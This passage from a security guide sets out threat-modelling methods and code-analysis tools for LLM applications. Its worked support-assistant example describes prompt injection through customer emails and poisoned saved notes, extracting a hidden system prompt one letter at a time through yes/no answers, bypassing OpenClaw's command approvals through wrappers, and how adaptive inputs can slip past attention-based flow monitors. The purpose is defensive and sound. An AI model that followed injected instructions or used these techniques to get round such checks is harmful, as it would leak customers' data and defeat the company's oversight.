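Trail of Bits recommends checking, for each significant change, whether it adds a component, a trust zone, a kind of attacker or a connection between zones. Someone should answer these questions before programmers merge the change into the product. For an application built on a language model, the following changes should also trigger a review:

- A tool gets a new description, new arguments, wider permissions or a different host.
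- A source gets new writers or readers, for example if the company starts indexing resolved customer emails.
- The company or its provider replaces the model, since models differ in how they treat conflicting instructions.
- The provider changes how long it keeps prompts or who may read them.
- A new group of people starts using the assistant, even if the code stays the same.
- A recorded trace contains a crossing that isn't in the register.

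Tools from outside companies are the hardest to monitor. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% (about 21% of all servers) had changed what they advertised, such as their description, software packages or network address. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but its remote address moved to a different host, so an application could start sending data to another computer under the same name in its register.

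Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 11.9% of server records in the same registry changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. At the average rate Bharti measured, a company that used ten servers would see about seven description changes a year, though most servers would have none and a few would have several. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and checking everything periodically. Concentrating on the servers that had changed most in the past missed about 80% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

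Neither study covers the tool descriptions that a model reads. The registry doesn't store them, and the descriptions Bharti tracked are summaries of at most 100 characters. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of its servers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The company should therefore take its own hash of each tool's description and arguments when someone approves them, and block the tool if the hash changes.

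A server's version number doesn't reliably show whether its tools have changed. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools gave responses that differed from their first ones, although every server's version number stayed the same. Some differences are harmless, such as those from a tool that reported current conditions. But a hash of a tool's description, like a version number, can miss a change in behaviour, so the company also has to repeat the register's tests at regular intervals.

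If the company adds the courier's parcel-tracking tool, the map gains two sources (the tool's description and results) and one sink (its arguments). The map grows from 24 routes to 40, and the company needs a rule for the 16 new ones before anyone turns the tool on.

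## Threat-modelling methods compared

Threat-modelling methods give analysts a systematic way to look for problems at each crossing that a boundary map doesn't show, such as a forged sender address or a missing log entry, and to decide which to deal with first. STRIDE, the best known, covers ordinary attacks well, but its definitions fit prompt injection badly. Methods that assume the model may act for an attacker work better for injection but can miss ordinary attacks. Researchers have tested few of these methods, usually on only one or two systems.

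### STRIDE

STRIDE, which comes from Microsoft, is named after six types of threat:

| Threat | What the attacker does | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Uses someone else's identity | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changes stored data or data in transit | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Acts in a way that nobody can trace to them | Accountability |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Confidentiality |
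| Denial of service | Stops legitimate users from using the system | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains permissions they should not have | Authorisation |

In STRIDE, the analyst starts with a data flow diagram and considers each type of threat at each component or boundary crossing. This produces a list of threats and possible controls. STRIDE doesn't rank the threats, so the analyst needs another method for that.

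In the 2023 threat model for AI Village, a community concerned with AI security, GTKlondike filled in a table for the component on each side of a boundary. Each table had a row for every STRIDE category and columns for strengths and weaknesses. GTKlondike also recorded assumptions, such as that the application checked who could use the model but not what the model could access. GTKlondike left out denial of service and found seven weaknesses, four of them between outside sources and the model. One was that staff might send private information to a third party, which can happen without an attacker.

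GTKlondike advised limiting the consequences of prompt injection because there was "not a lot we can do directly" to prevent it. The exercise illustrates the method without testing it, since the application was hypothetical and the list was meant as a starting point.

### A healthcare assistant, one element at a time

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) gives a more detailed example. It models a system that takes questions from patients and doctors. An orchestrator plans the work, fetches patient records and consults outside services such as a translator and a medical knowledge base. A language model helps plan and write the answer.

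Nagaraja and Bahsi used a version of STRIDE that assigns certain threat types to each kind of element in the diagram:

| Element | Threat types considered | Number in the diagram | Combinations to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | 5 | 10 |
| Process | All six | 7 | 42 |
| Data store | All except spoofing and elevation of privilege | 4 | 16 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 33 | 99 |

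A full analysis would therefore cover 167 combinations. For lack of space, the paper works through one element of each kind, or 15 combinations.

The threats an analyst considers depend heavily on how they draw the language model in the diagram. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew it as a process because the healthcare organisation would run it on its own computers. They say they would have drawn a hosted model as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. The support assistant's model is hosted, so an analyst following this rule would not consider tampering or elevation of privilege at the model, even though an email containing injected instructions works the same way wherever the model runs.

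The analyst might still find the injection on the flow into the model, because Nagaraja and Bahsi list prompt injection as tampering with both a data flow and the model. But it is safer to draw a hosted model as a process in the provider's zone and consider all six threat types.

### Are flows inside a boundary safe?

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight boundaries around the users, the healthcare platform, the outside services, the orchestrator, exchanges with the model, the source of model updates, model management, and the logs. The study treats components inside a boundary as trusted and generally excludes them from direct analysis. The follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), keeps the eight boundaries and assumes that flows inside them are secure.

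This assumption saves a lot of work, but it fails for the support assistant. Only five of the 13 flows in the assistant's diagram pass between organisations. If the company drew one boundary around itself, an analyst could skip the other eight, including those that save notes and return order records. An instruction in a customer's email would cross the company's boundary only once, even if a saved note later carried it into other sessions.

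The healthcare system has a similar route. The orchestrator's task executor receives text from the outside knowledge base. Intermediate results go into a store called the data pipeline, where the task planner can read them. All three components are inside one boundary, and an injection in the outside text can pass between them however much they trust one another.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's own findings also contradict the assumption. The first study lists tampering with the data pipeline as a threat. The follow-up includes poisoning of the orchestrator's memory and one patient's information leaking into another's session. The first boundary even groups patients with doctors, who need different permissions.

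The assumption is reasonable only if the components inside the boundary serve people with the same permissions and the check at the boundary keeps out anything that could act as an instruction. A check that admits only an order number would meet the second condition, unlike one that admits a whole email. The assumption has some support, since many attacks on the orchestrator require access to its internal systems, which the organisation may have secured separately, but an attack that uses poisoned text from the knowledge base doesn't require that access.

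### The model as a threat actor

NCC Group has a method that begins by distrusting the model. It is called Models-As-Threat-Actors and comes from nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*. The analyst needs a diagram of the architecture and a list of everything the model can access, then considers four goals an attacker might have:

1. Use the model's access to read or change protected data.
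2. Influence the answers that other users receive.
3. Poison the training data to change the model's behaviour.
4. Obtain or misuse the model's own assets, such as secrets in its prompt or its computing power.

For each goal, the analyst can consult a list of 25 kinds of attack. The main design rule is to deny the model anything the company would deny an attacker. The result is a set of limits on the model's access and checks on its output.

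Some of the listed attacks work even if the attacker never sees the model's text. In nccdavid's example, a service asks a model whether a joke is funny and returns only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker makes the answer depend on whether the first letter of the hidden system prompt is in the first half of the alphabet. Each reliable answer halves the possibilities, so about five answers reveal one letter. An analyst who assumed the service's output was too short to leak anything would miss this attack.

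Taken literally, the design rule would make the support assistant useless, because the company wouldn't give an attacker access to any orders. nccdavid acknowledges that a model with no access to data or actions is safest but of limited use, and recommends restricting the model to what the end user may access. When the assistant handles an email, the end user is the customer who wrote it, not the employee who asked for a draft.

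The method can also cover failures that involve no attacker. nccdavid describes a factory where a model decides when to shut down dangerous equipment. The factory can keep the model and add ordinary checks that stop the equipment under known dangerous conditions, even if the model fails to act. Both this case and the main architecture are illustrations, and nccdavid reports no test of how many threats analysts find with the method.

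### One email, two methods

The two methods give different results for a customer's email entering the support assistant's context. An analyst using STRIDE might find the following:

| Threat type | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | The sender forges another customer's address |
| Tampering | Someone alters the email before it arrives |
| Repudiation | The logs don't show which email led to an order lookup |
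| Information disclosure | The customer's personal details end up in the provider's log |
| Denial of service | Thousands of long emails use up the company's budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | The sender gets the assistant to use its access to other people's orders |

The tampering row shows why STRIDE can miss prompt injection. GTKlondike defines tampering as a malicious change to stored data or data in transit. A customer who writes an instruction in their own email has not changed anybody else's data, and the email arrives as they wrote it. To catch the injection, an analyst has to interpret tampering more broadly, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, or recognise it as elevation of privilege. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection will probably do one of these, but a newcomer may not.

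In NCC Group's method, the analyst assumes that the model acts for the sender once it has read the email, and checks what the model could do. It could look up any order, search internal documents, save a false note for later sessions and send a reply from the company's address. The company would not give a stranger any of these powers, so each needs a limit. The analyst doesn't have to predict the wording of the injection, or even recognise the email as an attack.

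| Problem | STRIDE at this crossing | Model as threat actor |
|---|---|---|
| Forged sender address | Found | Easily missed |
| Instruction in the email | Depends on how the analyst reads the definitions | Assumed from the start |
| Access to another customer's order | Found | Found |
| False note that affects later sessions | Found only by following the data further | Found |
| No record of which email caused a lookup | Found | Easily missed |
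| Customer's details in the provider's log | Found | Easily missed |
| Excessive use of the model | Found | Found, through the list of attacks |

These results come from applying the two methods to an invented example, and another analyst might fill in some rows differently. But the pattern follows from the methods' starting points. STRIDE covers the security of the boundary crossing, whereas NCC Group's method covers what a hostile email could achieve after it crosses the boundary.

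### Layers and catalogues

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO in 2025 for systems built from agents. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. An analyst assigns the system's components to these layers, looks for threats within and between layers, ranks the threats, and chooses controls.

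The search between layers matters most for the support assistant, because an email with injected instructions enters through data operations, influences the choice of tools in the agent framework, and does harm when a customer receives the reply. MAESTRO's layers group components by function, not by who controls them. Internal documents and customer emails both fall under data operations, so the company would still need its map to separate them.

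Other well-known resources are catalogues of threats rather than procedures. OWASP lists the top ten risks for applications built on language models, and has separate lists for agents that cover threats such as memory poisoning and tool misuse. Microsoft recommends OWASP's guide to agentic threats for workflows that use tools. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems arranged by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or stealing data. In a 2025 paper, Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques in ATLAS, six of them specific to language models. MITRE revises the catalogue, so these numbers have probably changed.

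A catalogue can remind an analyst of an attack they would otherwise forget, but it doesn't show where that attack could enter a particular system. Catalogues also don't match exactly. Nagaraja and Bahsi found no direct ATLAS equivalent for OWASP's "insecure output handling", which concerns applications that use a model's output without checking it. Jedrzejewski and colleagues, however, pair that entry with an ATLAS technique for extracting the system prompt.

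The numbering of the OWASP list changes between editions. In the edition that Nagaraja and Bahsi used in 2025, "LLM06" meant disclosure of sensitive information. In a later edition, number six is excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom or access than it needs. A company should therefore record a threat's name and the edition of the list as well as the number.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and classifies the threats by severity and by the kind of application they affect. It also considers seven design choices, such as where prompts come from, which resources the model can access and whether customers share infrastructure. An analyst could use these distinctions to filter a long catalogue of threats. For the support assistant, they could set aside attacks on continuous learning, because the assistant doesn't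 retrain its model, and concentrate on attacks that involve outside text and access to company data.

### Attack trees and risk scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi's follow-up uses *attack trees* to show how an attacker might combine threats, which a list of separate threats doesn't do. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into steps. An AND means the attacker needs every step below it, while an OR means any one is enough.

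A tree for the original support assistant, before the company limits order lookups, might look like this:

```
GOAL: an outsider receives another customer's order details

AND
  1. The outsider's instructions reach the model
       OR  in an email
       OR  in the delivery instructions on an order
       OR  in a saved note
  2. The other customer's details reach the context
       OR  through an order lookup
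       OR  through a saved note
  3. The assistant's reply to the outsider includes the details
```

If the company limits the lookup to the sender's own orders, it closes one route to step 2 but leaves the route through the saved notes open. A check that reliably blocked step 3 would stop the whole attack. The tree therefore makes it easier for the company to compare controls than a table of individual threats does.

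Nagaraja and Bahsi built trees for three goals and published the results for one, interfering with medical procedures. They identified five broad ways to achieve it, including prompt injection, poor separation of sessions and tampering with the model. They then gave each resulting risk a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, and multiplied the two:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
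|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised medical procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood is that of the most plausible attack path. This avoids averaging an easy attack with several difficult ones, but it ignores the number of alternatives. If an attacker has five independent ways to reach a goal, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 67%, yet the score is the same as if there were only one.

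The scores are also judgements rather than measurements, and Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to ask healthcare and security professionals to validate them. Until then, the case study shows how to apply the method but not whether it ranks risks correctly.

### Starting from assets

In its 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft objects to multiplying likelihood by impact. On Nagaraja and Bahsi's scales, a catastrophic but rare event scores 5, while a minor and almost certain one scores 10. Microsoft argues that such scores make severe risks too easy to dismiss, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. It recommends prioritizing risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automated controls, whereas rare but severe ones may call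 for human review.

The argument from scale is weaker for a small system. If the support assistant handled 500 emails a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once every five and a half years. But that calculation applies only to accidents, because an attacker who knows which email causes the failure can send it on purpose. A severe attack therefore deserves attention even if it never occurs in ordinary use.

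Microsoft's procedure begins by identifying what to protect, which can include users' safety and trust, the integrity of instructions and the effects of an agent's actions, as well as data. The analyst also asks what the system must never do, then maps how it really works and considers both deliberate and accidental misuse. After these steps, the analyst ranks the risks and plans a response to each, including ways to detect failures that the controls don't prevent.

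The company might decide that the support assistant must never send one customer's details to another or promise a refund that nobody has approved. The second rule covers honest mistakes as well as attacks, since an employee might trust a well-written draft and send it without noticing that the refund policy doesn't apply. An analyst using STRIDE or NCC Group's method could easily miss such a mistake, because both concentrate on attackers.

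Microsoft expects the model to misunderstand instructions sometimes and wants the architecture to limit the damage. It calls prompt assembly "a first-class security boundary", which fits the map's treatment of the function that joins an email to the developer's instructions. It also says many teams find failures more likely in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries. This is consistent with the problem of flows inside a boundary, but Microsoft gives no figures. The guidance also has no worked example or evaluation.

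### A test on a system that reads customer emails

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a working application quite similar to the support assistant. The application belongs to a small or medium-sized company, and it reads emails and PDF attachments from customers and generates market reports for them. Its diagram contains 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties.

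The researchers searched the literature for methods suited to such systems and selected three. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE-based threats for groups of assets. ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds prompts and models to the diagram as assets and uses software to help find threats to them. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's top ten, leaving out one category that didn't apply to this system.

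| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoning of data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Excessive use of resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Weaknesses in the supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unsafe handling of output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
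| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leakage of the system prompt | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine categories, and the other two methods covered four each. The missed categories matter for boundaries because excessive agency includes the confused deputy problem, and unsafe output handling includes the database and web flaws that occur when an application runs whatever the model writes.

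The result for prompt injection depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to categories. The STRIDE-based method included a similar threat, "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates outside input to change a model's behaviour, but the researchers assigned a category only when the match was clear. They also examined only the processes that used a model and the flows directly in and out of them, so they may have missed problems further downstream.

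Seven members of the company's development team read a report of the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with supporting software, on all seven measures, including effort. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", so the team learned something useful even from an incomplete method. But the developers didn't apply the methods themselves, so their ratings can't show how much work each would take. They also said adopting a method would require templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a connection to the system where they track their work.

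### Language models that draft threat models

ThreMoLIA, a tool that Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed for LLM-integrated applications, uses a language model to do part of the analyst's work. It collects a system's design documents and earlier threat models, retrieves the relevant parts, adds threat catalogues, prompts the model to list threats and checks the result. Their 2025 paper reported only one early trial, with ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and a simple application. When the instructions were vague, ChatGPT's output was a question about whether to follow OWASP's list or ATLAS.

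*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a later, GPT-5-based version with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram using STRIDE. Both tools analysed two deliberately insecure applications. An expert then counted how many of the known flaws matched at least one threat on each tool's list.

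On AzureGoat, a cloud application with seven known flaws, ThreMoLIA covered all seven and Microsoft's tool four. VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer-support feature, had 63 known flaws:

| Tool and information supplied | Flaws covered |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, with the system's diagrams | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, with a data flow diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 of 63 |
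| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results combined | 58 of 63 |

ThreMoLIA's best results add up to 65 of 70 flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool. On VulnBank, the fairest comparison is probably 46 flaws for ThreMoLIA and 35 for Microsoft's tool, because ThreMoLIA had extra documentation when it scored higher.

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI support feature, but these account for only part of the gap in coverage between it and ThreMoLIA. Among the other 60 flaws, Microsoft's tool covered 39 and ThreMoLIA's best results covered 55.

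The two documented ThreMoLIA results also show why agreement between drafts is weak evidence of completeness. If the combined list of 58 flaws simply merges the two drafts, they had 48 flaws in common. A standard estimate based on that overlap, 54 × 52 ÷ 48, would put the total at about 58.5. Both drafts missed the same five flaws, but an analyst relying on this estimate might conclude that the combined list was almost complete.

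Other features of the test favour ThreMoLIA. Its own developers ran the comparison, and their score did not penalise false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have scored 100%. Adamov and colleagues argue, correctly, that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, but someone still has to review every threat listed. The two public applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise their designs.

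Two other studies are less encouraging. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting 5G network threats into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. Sorting threats is a narrower task than finding them, and a misclassified threat has still been identified. But a team that uses the categories to choose controls could choose the wrong ones.

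People may also accept a model's suggestions too readily. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) reports a pilot study in which 41 participants assessed security threats in two scenarios. Groups with access to a language model accepted more false threats, and everyone in those groups took the model's first advice. These groups also reported less security knowledge, which could explain some of the difference.

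Tools that draft threat models add a boundary. ThreMoLIA stores earlier threat models, which describe possible weaknesses in the company's systems, and parts of them go to the provider if the LLM is externally hosted. The company should therefore add the tool to its boundary map before using it on confidential designs.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ enough in what they start from and produce that a company can reasonably use more than one.

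| Method | Starts from | Produces | Treats the model as | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Data flow diagram | Threats at each element or crossing | A process, or an outside party if hosted | Logins, databases, logs and ordinary network traffic |
| Model as threat actor | Everything the model can access | Limits on access and checks on output | A possible attacker | Agents that read outside text and use tools |
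| Attack trees | An attacker's goal | Combinations of steps that achieve it | One possible step in an attack | Comparing controls against a few severe outcomes |
| Microsoft's guidance | Assets and forbidden actions | Ranked risks with planned responses | A component that will sometimes fail | Systems where honest mistakes can also do serious harm |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers | Threats within and between layers | One layer | Large systems with several agents or teams |
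| OWASP lists and ATLAS | Known risks and attacks | Reminders of what to consider | A target | Checking a finished analysis for omissions |
| Automated drafting | Diagrams and documents | A draft list of threats | Depends on the catalogue and prompt | A second opinion that an experienced analyst can review |

A small team with one afternoon could begin with NCC Group's method, because it needs only a list of what the model can access and leads directly to controls. The support assistant's developers could then apply STRIDE to the staff login, the order database and the logs, where its definitions fit well. An attack tree is worth the extra time for the worst outcomes, such as sending one customer's details to another. If the model only suggests headlines for an editor, a team could reasonably stop after NCC Group's method.

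## Finding boundary crossings by analysing code

Threat modelling covers only the boundary crossings that somebody has drawn. Source-code analysis can find some that people left out, and it works well on the ordinary code around a model. At the model call itself, the analysis has to predict what the model will do with each input, and the best predictions so far are based on how models handle ordinary text. A model may handle an attacker's text differently, so the analysis is better for adding crossings to a boundary map than for removing them.

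### Following data through ordinary code

*Taint analysis* marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows the mark through a program. Suppose the support assistant records the subject line of each email in a database:

```
1  subject = read_email().subject
2  today   = current_date()
3  title   = "Re: " + subject
4  run_sql("INSERT INTO log VALUES ('" + today + "')")
5  run_sql("INSERT INTO log VALUES ('" + title + "')")
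```

The analyser marks `subject` as tainted in line 1 because a customer wrote it. Line 3 builds `title` from `subject`, so `title` becomes tainted too. Line 5 passes tainted text to a sink that executes SQL, so the analyser reports a possible SQL injection. It doesn't report line 4, because the date came from the company's own computer.

The analyser doesn't have to run the program. If it can't read the code of a library function, it uses a *data-flow summary*, which lists the inputs that affect the function's output. For a function that converts text to capitals, the summary would list the text.

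### Why the analysis breaks at a model call

Now suppose the assistant uses a model to find the order number in an email:

```
policy = load_refund_policy()
email  = read_email().body
answer = model("Policy: " + policy + " Email: " + email +
               " Reply with the order number only.")
run_sql("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + answer)
```

No code describes how the model turns the prompt into an answer, so the analyser has no summary for the call. It must assume either that every input affects the answer, which produces many false alarms, or that none does, which leads it to miss real attacks. The boundary map's rule for combining data is based on the first assumption. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that two established analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, in effect use the second and lose any flow that passes through a model.

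Some tools avoid the problem by starting their analysis at the model's output. TaintP2X, for example, treats all of it as tainted and follows it to dangerous functions. This can find flaws like the one in LangChain's maths chain, but it doesn't show whose text could trigger them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) credits two earlier projects, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, with showing that model output can trigger such flaws in agent frameworks and applications.

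### How PRISM labels a model call

PRISM, the method that Xu, Cheng and colleagues developed, tries to supply the missing summary. It represents a model call as:

```
o = M(T[p_1, ..., p_n])
```

T is the prompt template, the fixed text a programmer wrote with gaps in it. Each p is a *placeholder*, a value the program puts into one of the gaps. M is the model and o is its output. For each placeholder, PRISM predicts whether its content reaches the output.

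The prediction uses labels based on two dimensions. The first is how much of the input's information the output preserves:

| Level | What the output preserves | Example from the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wording | The reply repeats a sentence from the email |
| 3 | Meaning | The model translates the email from French |
| 2 | Main points | The model summarises a long complaint |
| 1 | A single signal | The model answers "yes" when asked if the customer wants a refund |
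| 0 | Nothing | The reply shows no trace of the input |

The second dimension is the form of the output, which can be natural language, structured data or something executable, such as code or a command. The form affects how dangerous the output is, because a command in a sentence does nothing until a program runs it.

The researchers derived 15 labels from these dimensions and added ten after reviewing 200 real examples. Each of the 25 labels names a specific relationship, such as "Fragment Copy", "Translation" or "Binary Decision", and an input can have several. Four labels mean that the input's content doesn't show in the output:

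- *Ignored*: the input had no observable effect.
- *Missing Context*: the model lacked information it needed to use the input.
- *Missing Capabilities*: the model lacked a tool or ability it needed.
- *Policy Refusal*: the model refused for safety or policy reasons.

If N is the set of these four labels, the prediction is:

```
reach(p) = false   if every label of p is in N
reach(p) = true    otherwise
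```

The output is tainted if any tainted input reaches it. A separate analysis then uses the source code, but not the labels, to predict whether the output reaches a dangerous sink. PRISM reports a flow only if both predictions are positive.

Language models assign the labels by comparing each input with the output of a completed call. In the main test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4 labelled each case separately, then read one another's reasons for up to three rounds. PRISM kept the labels that at least two models supported.

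### One call, worked through

Suppose a customer writes "Where is my kettle? It's order 4417", and the model in the earlier code answers "4417". PRISM might analyse the call like this:

1. The email gets the label "Keyword Echo", because the order number appears in both the email and the answer. The refund policy gets "Ignored".
2. The email therefore reaches the output, and the policy doesn't.
3. The email is tainted because a customer wrote it, so the answer is tainted too.
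4. The code pastes the answer into an SQL command, so PRISM reports a flow from the email to the database.

If the prompt were used to decide whether the customer was entitled to a refund, the policy would help determine the answer and would get the label "Binary Decision". PRISM would then predict that both inputs reach the output. A label therefore applies to a variable only within a particular call.

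### How accurate the predictions are

Xu and colleagues built their dataset from open-source Python applications. They reconstructed the prompts, filled in plausible values and ran them, which gave 8,119 input-output pairs. Three models labelled the pairs, and the researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. The models' kappa was 0.77. On 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled, the kappa for all five labellers was 0.72. People can evidently apply the labels fairly consistently, although labellers can agree and still be wrong.

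To test the predictions, three reviewers examined 353 combinations of an input and a dangerous sink. They judged that an attacker who controlled the input could influence what reached the sink in 110 of them. The main measure is F1, which combines two others:

```
precision = correct alarms / all alarms
recall    = correct alarms / all real flows
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
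```

A method that raises an alarm every time has perfect recall but lower precision. F1 is high only if both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask one model to judge the whole flow (best of four models) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four models for the code step) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM's reported precision and recall imply that it missed 7 real flows and raised 39 false alarms, but the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each.

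The labels' contribution is also unclear. In the full dataset, they ruled out only 7.0% of inputs. At that rate, they would remove about 25 of the 353 combinations, but PRISM raised about 200 fewer false alarms than marking everything would, so most of that improvement must come from the second step, in which a language model traces the output through the code. Splitting the question seems to help, since DeepSeek scored 62.8% when it judged the whole flow and 78.6% as part of PRISM. But the researchers give no result for the second step without the labels.

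The labels made little difference to a related task, finding all the code that affects a prompt's output. Leaving out code that fed only ignored inputs shortened the result by an average of 1.1% across all 295 files and 23.1% across the 14 files where it removed anything.

### Six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw

The researchers also tested PRISM on the code before and after the fixes for six known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. PRISM classified all 12 versions correctly. A single model judging the whole flow classified nine correctly, and flagging every version got six right.

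They illustrate the method with CVE-2026-22175. In their account, an attacker's message contains a command that reads a protected password file. OpenClaw runs the command if the model turns the message into a tool call, but the source code alone can't show whether the model will do so. The message was labelled "Content Expansion" in the vulnerable version, because the model generated an action from it, and "Policy Refusal" in the fixed version.

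The public vulnerability records describe the flaw differently. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail*, attackers could bypass OpenClaw's stored command approvals with *wrappers*, which are programs that run other commands. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26007* (2026) explains that OpenClaw saved the approval for the wrapper instead of the command inside it. Permanently approving one harmless command therefore also allowed other commands that used the same wrapper. The project's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA GWQP 86Q6 W47G* (2026), places the fault in the code that analyses wrappers and lists version 2026.2.23 as the fix.

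Even with that code corrected, an attacker's message could still lead the model to request the command, but the old approval would no longer cover it. The enforcement point is between the model's output and the command line, whereas PRISM's labels describe the crossing from the message to the output. PRISM gave the right answer for both versions, but the model's refusal doesn't match the repair in the advisory.

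The six cases are also a weak test of whether PRISM can find unknown flaws, because the researchers already had the attack text and used only attacks they could reproduce on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The result shows that PRISM can recognise a known attack from the model's response.

### When an attacker chooses the input

A label describes what a model did with one value. Suppose an order record contains the delivery note "leave with a neighbour", and the assistant drafts a reply that gives only the dispatch date. The note would be labelled "Ignored", so PRISM would predict that this field doesn't reach the reply. Another customer could use the same field to give the model an instruction, and the model might follow it. If it did, the prediction would be wrong, even though the code and the template were the same.

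PRISM's test offers some evidence on how often this matters, because the reviewers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the input. They judged that attacker-influenced content could still reach the sink in four of the 30 combinations labelled "Ignored", or 13.3%. That is well below the 31.2% for all combinations, so the label is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out an attack.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that shares two authors with the PRISM paper. Its tool, also called Sightline, estimates flows from a model's *attention*, the weights that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. The paper proves that low attention to an input doesn't rule out a flow. In its example, one part of a model gives an input a weight of about two in a billion, but when the input changes, its weight rises almost to 1 and the model produces a different answer.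 The paper proves a similar result for methods that measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

The proofs use purpose-built models, so they show what is possible, not what is common. In the researchers' data from one real model, none of the 11,746 true flows had attention nearly as faint. Sightline therefore relies on a statistical guarantee. It uses labelled calls to set a threshold that misses, on average, at most a chosen share of true flows. With that share set at 1%, it removed 43.9 to 65.6% of the false flows across four models and missed about 1% of the true ones.

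This guarantee holds only if new calls resemble the labelled ones, and an attacker can choose an input that doesn't. Xu and colleagues also replayed attacks on an agent, and a rule that used Sightline's results blocked all 34 harmful calls. But those attacks came from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, and weren't designed to evade Sightline. Nasr and colleagues' tests of other defences show how much adaptive attackers can change such results.

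Sightline is much faster and cheaper than labelling calls the way PRISM does. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while one labelling model takes about 13 seconds and costs about four cents per input. The support assistant's model is hosted, so the company can't read its attention, but it can run the recorded prompt and answer through an open-weight model and read that model's attention instead. This was about as accurate as reading the original model's attention in the researchers' test, although they used open models and treated them as closed.

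The company could use either tool to decide which crossings to examine first, but it would be a mistake to delete a row from the boundary register because a tool found that the model ignored an ordinary input.

### Recovering what a tool can do

Other programs analyse the code that a tool call runs. Shi and colleagues' DCIChecker compares that code with the tool's description. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses it to generate a *manifest*, a list of the permissions an MCP server needs. The idea comes from Android, where an app must declare if it needs access to the camera or the internet. AgentBound's permissions include reading files, contacting other computers and running commands.

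A language model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, giving a reason for each permission. A second model compares the drafts with the code and merges the drafts into one manifest. The software rejects any permission that isn't on the standard list.

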